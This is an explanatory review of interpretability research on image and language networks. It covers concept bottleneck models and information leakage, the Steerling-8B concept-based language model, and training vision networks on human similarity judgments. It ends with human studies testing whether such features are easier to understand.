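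Another experiment tested whether bottlenecks make networks less likely to rely on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%. Several species share a wing colour, so each colour appears against several backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

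### How a concept's value can carry something else

Suppose that species A and species B both have red wings and that no other concept on the list distinguishes them. For the "red wing" concept, g predicts 0.7 whenever it sees A and 0.9 whenever it sees B. Both values are above 0.5, so the model is right about the wing every time. But f can also use the difference between them, for example by computing

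$$\text{score for B} = 10\,(\hat{c} - 0.8)$$

and answering B when the score is positive. The score is −1 for A and +1 for B, so the model identifies every bird correctly. The difference might come from the beak or the background, but it can't come from whether the wing is red, because both species have red wings. "It chose B because the wing is red" would be a false explanation.

This is leakage, meaning information that passes through a concept's value but isn't part of the concept. Rounding both values to 1 removes it. The score is then 2 for both species, so the model can no longer distinguish them.

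Leakage also means that an accurate correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of A, confirms that the wing is red and raises the value for "red wing" from 0.7 to 1, the model changes its answer from A to B.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts give about the answer when the true concepts are already known:

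$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. If A and B are equally common, knowing that the wing is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. Knowing the predicted value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit before rounding and zero after it.

The leaked information can have little to do with the concept that carries it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raised its score for the correct answer, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept.

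*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could harm patients. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode information about spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value then unknowingly changes the information about spread that the model uses.

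A model can have this problem even when its accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still got every answer right. The other, which was trained with a tenth as much weight on concepts, fell to about 33% accuracy.

They identified four causes:

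- The weight λ is too low.
- The concept values can hold more than the labels do, as when the label is yes or no but the value can be any number.
- The list of concepts is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- The function f is too simple for the task, so g does some of its work. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is awkward because designers often choose a simple f to make the final step easy to read. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values often made training fail.

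### Measurements and remedies

To compare models, Parisini and colleagues score each concept by how much more its predicted value reveals about the answer than its true value does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

They then average the scores over the concepts. "Red wing" would score 1, the maximum. Over eight datasets, the correlation between this average and the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it tracks the harm leakage causes. However, the score measures each concept separately, so a model with a hundred concepts can have a low average and still pass a lot of hidden information to f, which combines them all.

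The most reliable remedy for leakage is a strict bottleneck, which passes only zeros and ones to f. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested three strict designs and three soft ones, which pass graded values or lists of numbers. The strict designs leaked almost nothing on any of three image collections, while the soft ones leaked consistently.

Another proposal keeps graded concept values but penalises any information in them beyond the concept itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires a concept's value to contain the concept but allows it to contain other information too. When Alshami and colleagues tested a model based on this idea, it identified 74% of birds, slightly more than any other bottleneck model. But it got only 72% of the bird attributes right, compared with 95 to 96% for the others,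 so its concept values were less trustworthy.

*Concept embedding models* go in the opposite direction and give each concept more room. For every picture, the network computes two lists of numbers for each concept, v⁺ for present and v⁻ for absent. It mixes them according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

$$v = p\,v^{+} + (1-p)\,v^{-}$$

The function f receives v, which can contain almost anything about the picture. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but the concepts may contribute little to that accuracy. On the bird photographs, accuracy stayed about the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts from the list. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

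### A strict bottleneck or a side channel

A strict bottleneck is only as good as its list of concepts. Alshami and colleagues found the following accuracies:

| Image collection | Strict bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which are broad parts that many classes share. Even a classifier given the true concepts for every image reached only about 12% accuracy. The strict models came close to that limit. The soft models far exceeded it, so most of their correct answers must have depended on something other than the named concepts. Yet these models predicted the concepts with 98 to 99% accuracy, so someone who checked only that number would have thought their explanations were excellent.

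A side channel is an open way around the bottleneck. The function f receives the concepts plus some further information r(x) taken directly from the picture:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c},\, r(x))$$

This restores accuracy when the list is incomplete, but Koh and colleagues point out that it makes corrections unreliable. If a user changes "red wing" to "no red wing" and the answer stays the same, wing colour may be irrelevant, or r(x) may also contain the wing colour. In the worst case, f does not use the concepts at all.

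Such a model can even get an excellent leakage score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic design 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts, so training didn't push hidden information into its concept values.

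A leaky bottleneck in effect has an undeclared side channel, and it is usually better to declare one, because designers can then measure how much of the answer passes through it and penalise the network for relying on it. If the explanation matters more than the last few points of accuracy, a strict bottleneck is better still, provided the list of concepts is good enough. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing the list first by training several classifiers on the true concepts. If none does well, designers can add concepts or accept that the task doesn't suit this approach. Knee grading suits it well because radiologists define the grade by the same concepts, but few tasks come with such a list.

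### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Language is difficult because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. Early concept bottlenecks for text avoided this problem by handling only narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories using concepts that ChatGPT generated.

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a general language model with 8 billion parameters and a much longer list of concepts. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first model that can trace any word it generates to its prompt, to human concepts and to its training data. Guide Labs published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

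The list came from short tags that a language model attached to 44 million passages of text. Software grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "infant feeding nutrition" and "blockchain-based digital assets". A smaller model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) with these concepts.

Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, it splits its activations h into three parts:

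$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the named concepts, where k_i is the strength of concept i at that point and K_i is a direction the model learns for it. The second sum covers a much larger set of concepts that nobody named in advance. The residual ε is whatever remains. The score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it splits into the same parts, which shows exactly how much "infant feeding nutrition" added to the score for "milk".

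Because the residual includes everything that the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original activations. All the information still gets through, so this is a side-channel design rather than a strict bottleneck. Training has to make the network rely on the named part, so Guide Labs randomly removes the residual, often replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, and penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

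Deciding through named concepts seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

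To check the concept names, Guide Labs showed nine participants words typical of each of 100 concepts and asked them to write their own names for the concepts. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human ones 3.50, and the names of similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the groups of text. But the typical words came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so the study doesn't show that the model's internal values match the names.

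The labels also apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens. During training, a concept counts as correctly detected if it is strong at any point in the passage. The model's output showing which concepts contributed to a single word is therefore more specific than the labels it was trained on.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because changing a named concept's strength changes the word scores by a known amount. But the sum comes at the end of the calculation. If earlier layers have already determined that the word will be "milk", the strength of the infant feeding concept may be a result of that decision rather than a cause of it. Guide Labs says it doesn't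 claim to make the whole model understandable.

Researchers still have to name the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These names need the same tests as any other post hoc label.

### Exact contributions from concepts without names

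Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, give up the prepared list but keep the exact sum. They start with a special kind of image network whose calculation, for any one picture, reduces to a weighted sum. They then insert a sparse autoencoder partway through, and the rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction. Unlike Steerling-8B, FaCT has no residual, so everything that affects the answer passes through the learned concepts. The score for a class is simply

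$$\text{score} = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k$$

In one picture of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. The same method traces each concept back to the pixels that activated it. On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the original networks. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of contribution, accuracy fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance, which suggests that the contributions identify what the network relies on.

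Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale, after seeing the ten pictures that activated each concept most. They found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the original network's units. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because the chart includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and unusually low scores tend to rise when measured again. The ratings show only that volunteers could see a pattern, not that they could predict what the network would do.

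A concept's contribution can be exact even when its name is poor. In one example, FaCT mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball. The sum showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports, which usefully explains the mistake. But an automatic naming tool called the limb concept "flexible", and that was the best of its three suggestions.

### Does a named unit carry the named meaning?

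Rudin's argument is strongest on whether the network uses the features named in an explanation. If f computes the answer from a few values, we know those values produced it. The standard reply is that a unit called "red wing" may still respond to something other than red wings.

In the bird training data, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network can predict all 112 attributes by recognizing the species, without using the part of the image that shows the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised this issue early, using the same bird and knee data as Koh and colleagues.

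Alshami and colleagues tested bottleneck models on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and detected the loss of the old one 50 to 61% of the time. We would expect this if "red wing" meant "a species that has red wings" to the models. The strict bottlenecks did no better than the soft ones. Rounding a concept's value removes extra information from it, but can't make it depend on the wing.

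The researchers also used three methods to estimate which pixels each concept depended on, and compared those pixels with outlines of the relevant part. On Pascal-Part and PartImageNet, all three methods found that no more than 23% of the influence came from inside the outline. On birds, the share ranged from 22 to 68%, mostly depending on the method, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Pixels outside the outline can also be useful for detecting a part, since the rest of a bird helps to locate its wing. But these results and those from the altered pictures suggest that many units detect something that accompanies the concept they are named for, rather than the concept itself.

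Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, share Rudin's view that an explanation should be part of the calculation that produces the answer. They also object that names for learned concepts are subjective, so their networks give each pixel a weight and add up the results. In one of their experiments, this wasn't enough by itself. A simple version of the network classified shapes accurately, and its weights did produce its answers, but they identified the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. The network had computed the answer in earlier layers and then spread it over the picture in a pattern that meant nothing to a person. A better design for the later layers largely fixed this.

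Rudin's rules for predicting rearrest avoid the problem because they use a defendant's age and past offences, which are on record and which anyone can check. In a concept bottleneck, the concepts come from g, an opaque neural network. The step from concepts to answer can be as readable as Rudin's rules, but the step from pixels to concepts still needs the tests that researchers apply to any other named feature.

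## Training representations to match human similarity judgments

Designers can train a network on people's similarity judgments instead of writing the list of concepts that a concept bottleneck needs. If people pair a lizard with a dog rather than with a fern, training moves the network's representation of the lizard closer to its representation of the dog, without anyone having to define "animal".

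Ordinary training leaves plenty of room for such changes. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that a classifier has to keep tabby cats separate from every other class, but nothing directly encourages it to place tabbies nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Similarly, when a network learns to match pictures with captions, the exact position of a group of pictures barely affects the training score once the group is far enough from all the others.

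### How a simple map can do harm

The method that needs the least compute leaves the network unchanged and reweights its final activations with a matrix W fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. The 2022 study used this method to find out what networks encode, and the 2023 paper tested whether the reweighted representations were also better for other tasks.

They were much worse with a naive fit. The table shows the results for a large version of CLIP. The last row is the average accuracy at recognizing classes from five examples of each.

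| | Original | Naive map | Global-local map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on new objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Pictures that keep their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy with five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The naive map does harm because the THINGS judgments mostly compare unrelated objects. They contain almost no information about what distinguishes one breed of dog from another, so W can nearly erase that distinction without predicting people's choices less accurately.

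The remedy was to penalize two kinds of damage. The full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w}I\rVert_F^2$$

L_global is the error in predicting people's choices. L_local measures how much each picture's similarities to other pictures change, with most weight on its close neighbours. In the last term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations as they are, and w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries. This term is zero if W only enlarges or shrinks the whole map. α and λ set the balance between the terms. Most of the protection of neighbours comes from the last term, since 73.7% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour even without L_local.

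The resulting global-local map changes the broad arrangement and mostly preserves the details. Categories within a larger group, such as kinds of animal, generally move closer together, and the larger groups move apart. There are sensible exceptions, such as food and drink, which move closer to each other.

The two maps match human similarity judgments almost equally well, but their accuracy with five examples differs by 22 percentage points. A higher alignment score therefore doesn't show whether training has made the representations worse in other ways.

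Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a map to false judgments, in which the odd one out was never the object people had picked. This map either left performance unchanged or substantially reduced it, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the human judgments rather than extra fitting. However, the global-local map didn't consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that these networks don't encode the concepts people use.

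### AligNet, step by step

Retraining the whole network could add what a linear map can't, but it requires far more similarity judgments than people can supply. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a model of human judgments to generate the rest. Their method, AligNet, has five steps.

1. **Fit a teacher.** The researchers take SigLIP-So400m, a large image network trained on pictures with text, and fit a linear map to the THINGS judgments, with the same penalty for distorting the original map. Instead of single answers, they fit it to estimates of how likely people are to give each of the three possible answers. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rises from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.67%.
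2. **Sort new pictures.** They run about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through the teacher and use k-means to group them by similarity, ignoring ImageNet's own labels.
3. **Make sets of three.** They draw two pictures from one group and one from another, and repeat this ten million times.
4. **Label the sets.** The teacher's similarities give a probability that each pair in a set is the most similar.
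5. **Train students.** They adjust all the parameters of other networks, the students, until the students' probabilities match the teacher's.

These probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than a single choice. In an invented example with a lizard, a dog and a fern, the teacher might give 0.7 to the lizard and dog pair, 0.2 to the lizard and fern, and 0.1 to the dog and fern. A hard label would record only that the fern is the odd one out, while the soft label also records that the lizard is more like the fern than the dog is.

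If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{\text{pairs}} p_s\log\frac{p_s}{q_s} + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where B is the number of sets in a batch. The first term is zero when the student and teacher agree exactly. The second keeps the student's parameters θ close to their original values θ₀, so that the student retains most of what it had already learned.

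People compared only the THINGS photographs, and the teacher extrapolated from their judgments to over a million other pictures. The students learned about human judgments only through the teacher, so they also learned its mistakes where it extrapolated badly.

### What AligNet changed

To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse-grained questions show one picture from each of three categories, fine-grained questions show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary questions show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people answered each question, and a network scores a point when it matches the most popular answer.

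| Questions | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine-grained | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Class-boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% | 89.21% |

The largest student, ViT-L, rose from 35.45% to 68.60%, just outside the coarse-grained ranges. Before training, the worst networks scored barely above the chance level of 33% on these questions, even though some of them could already match people on class boundaries.

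A network can agree with people more than people agree with one another because the two scores measure different things. Suppose that four of the five participants reject the fern and one rejects the dog. To measure human agreement, the researchers compare each person's answer with the majority of the other four. The four who rejected the fern match and the fifth doesn't, so agreement is 80%. A network that rejects the fern matches the majority and scores 100%. Beating the human figure therefore shows that the network predicts the popular answer better than a typical participant does, not that it understands the pictures better. On THINGS, where the score counts individual answers, every student stayed below the ceiling.

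The students' uncertainty also matched people's more closely after training. People tend to answer more slowly when a question divides opinion. On coarse-grained questions, the correlation between people's response times and the networks' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterward. This matters for explanations because a network that is confident where people hesitate is grouping things differently, even when its choices match theirs.

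Some of the improvement had nothing to do with human judgments. The researchers repeated the procedure without fitting the teacher to people, and they also tried a linear map on each student. These are the accuracies on coarse-grained questions:

| Student | Original | Linear map only | Teacher not fitted to people | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
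| DINOv2 (pictures alone) | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP (pictures and text) | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

Imitating a better network accounted for nearly two thirds of ViT-B's gain. Imitating the same network reduced DINOv2's agreement with people, so all of its improvement came from the human judgments. The linear map worked nearly as well as AligNet for SigLIP but did little for ViT-B, as we would expect if networks trained only on ImageNet labels lack some of the concepts involved.

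The researchers also asked people about cases where AligNet and the version without human judgments disagreed. Every participant agreed with AligNet more often than with the other version.

AligNet also helped networks learn classes from a single example. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image collections, and on pictures of pets, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. Networks also got better at recognizing members of broad categories when those kinds of members hadn't appeared in training. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that often fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. We would expect the gains in single-example learning and broad categories once a network represents lizards as similar to other animals.

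### Training on visual detail

People also make much finer comparisons, for example between two pictures of the same kind of dog in different poses. The NIGHTS dataset contains about 20,000 sets of computer-generated images, each with a reference and two variations. The images in a set show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, and the dataset includes only sets on which six to ten people all agreed.

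Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tuned several image networks on these choices. If d_near is the network's distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and d_far its distance to the other, the error for one set is

$$\max(0,\; m + d_{\text{near}} - d_{\text{far}})$$

The error disappears once the chosen variation is closer by a margin m, which they set to 0.05. They then compared the tuned networks with the originals on other tasks:

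| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Dividing a picture into labelled regions | 16 of 20 |

Many of these comparisons score the same network in several ways, so they aren't independent, but the pattern is consistent. Counting may have improved because many NIGHTS images differ in how many objects they show.

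Tuning mostly reduced accuracy on standard classification of natural images. The accuracy of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, fell by 1.7 to 6.1 percentage points on six of seven image collections. People may judge two pictures from different classes to be very similar, so tuning on such judgments can make the classes harder to tell apart.

When Sundaram and colleagues tuned networks on the same number of THINGS judgments instead, the networks got worse at counting and at finding garments. This seems to conflict with the AligNet results, but two differences could explain it. The tasks were different, and knowing that an elephant is more like a lizard than like a football doesn't help with counting elephants. The methods also differed, since AligNet starts from a teacher's soft labels and penalizes changes to the student's parameters. No experiment here separates the two explanations.

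Too much tuning can also hurt performance. During tuning on NIGHTS, performance at finding garments rose quickly and then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its original level.

Later work has used the same data in other ways. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains CLIP's image network on the human judgments in NIGHTS before training it on captions. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) uses human-aligned networks to help reconstruct from brain activity what a person was looking at.

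### Training on where people look, and on brain activity

Similarity judgments don't show which parts of a picture matter to people. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used data on which parts of ImageNet pictures people find important for recognizing the object. Their "neural harmonizer" trains a network to classify pictures by relying on the same parts as people do, while maintaining classification accuracy.

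This method addresses the use condition more directly than similarity training does. A classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow could still represent the similarities between animals very well, but it would do badly if training also required it to rely on the animal's face. However, knowing which part of an image a network relies on isn't enough to identify the concept it uses. Two networks could both rely on the muzzle, one using its shape and the other the texture of its fur.

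Researchers have also tuned networks to predict recordings of brain activity, with small benefits so far. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that this tuning raised a small vision transformer's score for matching the brain from 0.529 to 0.535, while its task accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks showed the same trade-off, and the largest gain in matching the brain was 0.008.

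Ordinary training may make networks less like people in how they perceive images. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tested how well networks match people's perception of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) usually improve classification, but all three reduced agreement with people.

### Can a little alignment be worse than none?

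*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) presents a theoretical argument that suggests moderately human-like networks might learn worst. In its thought experiment, Alice wants to teach Bob about an object that only she can see. She can send only answers to questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the fern?", and Bob interprets them using his own sense of which things are similar.

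Let ε be the chance that Bob's map would give the opposite answer to Alice's. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C. If the maps agree completely, ε is 0 and C is 1. At ε = 0.1, Bob needs almost twice as many answers, and at ε = 0.3 more than eight times as many. At ε = 0.5, the answers tell him nothing. But if ε is 1, Bob can reverse every answer and learn as fast as if they agreed completely. Plotted against alignment, learning speed therefore forms a U.

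To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most aligned networks were best at learning from few examples, and the least aligned beat those in the middle. A test on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects showed the same pattern. When alignment was measured by agreement on questions like Alice's, the five most aligned networks averaged 54% accuracy, the five least aligned 50% and the five in the middle 42%.

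Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient but not necessary for these benefits, and that raising alignment into the middle range can do harm. The second conclusion is doubtful as advice about training. The theory predicts fast learning at low alignment only for networks that disagree with people more often than chance, and even the least aligned of the 491 networks may not do so. The study also compared networks that differed in many other ways, and didn't change the alignment of any one network.

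In later experiments, the naive and global-local maps raised CLIP's agreement with people to the same level, but the naive map impaired learning from few examples and the global-local map improved it. How each map changed the rest of the representation mattered more than the level of alignment, and high alignment with coarse-grained judgments isn't sufficient for learning well from few examples. A designer needs to check what the network has lost, but doesn't need to avoid a middle range of alignment.

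### Choosing the judgments

The best judgments to train on depend on which concepts the network's explanations will use. Coarse-grained judgments like those in THINGS suit a photo service that explains its choices with words like "animal" and "vehicle". A shop that wants to match photographs of the same garment would do better with the judgments in NIGHTS.

The judgments should also cover the kinds of things the network will be used on. On an older set of fine-grained ratings, AligNet improved agreement with people for animals and cars, but showed no clear advantage over simpler methods for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars. A hospital that wants a network to group X-rays as radiologists do should probably collect radiologists' judgments of X-rays rather than rely on judgments of everyday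 objects.

Whose judgments to use depends partly on who will read the explanations. The participants in Levels were fluent English speakers between 18 and 50, recruited online, and training on averages hides the disagreements that Marti and colleagues found even over common animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their method ignores context. For example, people would group a lizard with a dog in a biology lesson, but perhaps with a cactus in a book about deserts.

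Human judgments are the wrong target for some tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the examples of protein folding and drug design, where people's intuitions are poor guides and a network should match the laws of physics instead.

The computation needed to match human judgments depends on how the network was first trained. If it was trained on images paired with text, a linear map that preserves local structure takes little compute and may work nearly as well as full retraining. A network trained only on ImageNet labels probably needs a method like AligNet. Designers should test either kind of network's existing abilities before and after the change, including some that need finer distinctions than the human judgments contain.

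Training a network to match human similarity judgments also doesn't give it features that are easy to name. Rotating all of a network's activations together preserves every distance and cosine similarity but can completely change what each unit responds to. Similarity training can therefore group lizards with other animals without producing an "animal" unit.

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect their method to help make AI systems more interpretable, but their main results concern similarity, generalization and robustness. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* says it is still unclear how the method affects people's understanding of a network's features. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that networks with more human-like coarse-grained similarities tend to have more understandable features.

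## Testing whether matched representations are easier to understand

We might expect people to understand a network's features more easily if the network groups things as people do. According to *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, many researchers assume this, and some treat a network's ability to better predict how similar people judge things to be as a sign of interpretability. In 2026 the computer scientist Julien Colin and colleagues published three papers that tested this assumption by asking volunteers to find networks' features in pictures.

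### Earlier tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that later work builds on. Participants saw example images that activated one unit of InceptionV1 most and least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images, which a program had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Experts did no better than laypeople.

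The test was easy because the two new pictures came from opposite extremes. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports results for 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing new pictures near the extremes rather than at them, and accuracy dropped sharply. Participants had learned what a unit's strongest pictures looked like but much less about how the unit responds to other pictures.

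The 2023 study also found that networks that made more human-like decisions didn't have more understandable units. This is only indirect evidence about matched representations, since two systems can make the same decisions by different steps.

People can also do well on such tests without understanding the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants two copies of a picture, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. Participants chose correctly about 67% of the time after seeing synthetic images of what the unit responds to, and 60% of the time after seeing no examples at all. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have been correct 63% of the time.

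*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found a similar flaw in the two-picture test. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the weakly activating examples. If those examples show corn and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, participants can guess, even without knowing what the unit does, that the other picture is probably the answer.

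This makes the networks' scores hard to compare. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that the order reverses. If we instead divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, the two networks tie at about 57%.

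### The click test

In the new test, participants see only one new picture, so they can't succeed by elimination. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, which gives 7,680 features for most networks.
2. They choose one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they find the three features that contribute most to the answer of a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations. This gives 1,677 trials per network.
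3. In each trial, a participant sees a synthetic image that activates the feature strongly, nine photographs that also do, and heatmaps that show where in each photograph the feature responds.
4. The participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should appear.

A program makes each heatmap by hiding random parts of the photograph many times and recording how the feature's value changes. The new photograph also has a heatmap, but the participant doesn't see it. The resulting score, which the researchers call *localizability*, measures how well people can predict where a feature responds.

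Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value where the participant clicked, and p_μ the share whose values are no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ears, and 70% of the pixels in the new photograph have values at or below the average. A participant clicks on the edge of an ear, on a pixel whose value is at least as high as those of 91% of pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.85. A click on the grass, at 35%, would score 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

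The researchers treat 0.5, the score for a click on a spot of average value, as chance. Random clicking would usually score a little less. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its average score is 0.75 − p_μ/2, or 0.40 in this example. If the feature responded to a smaller area, p_μ would typically be higher and random clicks would score lower. Features with small active areas therefore don't get an advantage from lucky clicks.

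A more serious problem is that people may simply click on the main object. That kind of strategy worked well in the occlusion test. The 2026 papers do not report a version of the click test without explanations, so it is unclear how much of a score comes from understanding the feature.

### One network before and after tuning

The first study, *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, appeared at a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It compared DINOv2 with a copy tuned on the NIGHTS human judgments of visual detail. It also included DINOv3, a newer network whose training encourages features that respond to small regions. The study analysed answers from 119 participants. The click scores below are medians out of 100.

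| Network | Click score | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 tuned on human judgments | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

The tuned network scored significantly higher than both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. Since the tuned network started as a copy of DINOv2, its original design and training data can't explain the gain. This is the best evidence so far that training on human judgments can make features easier to understand.

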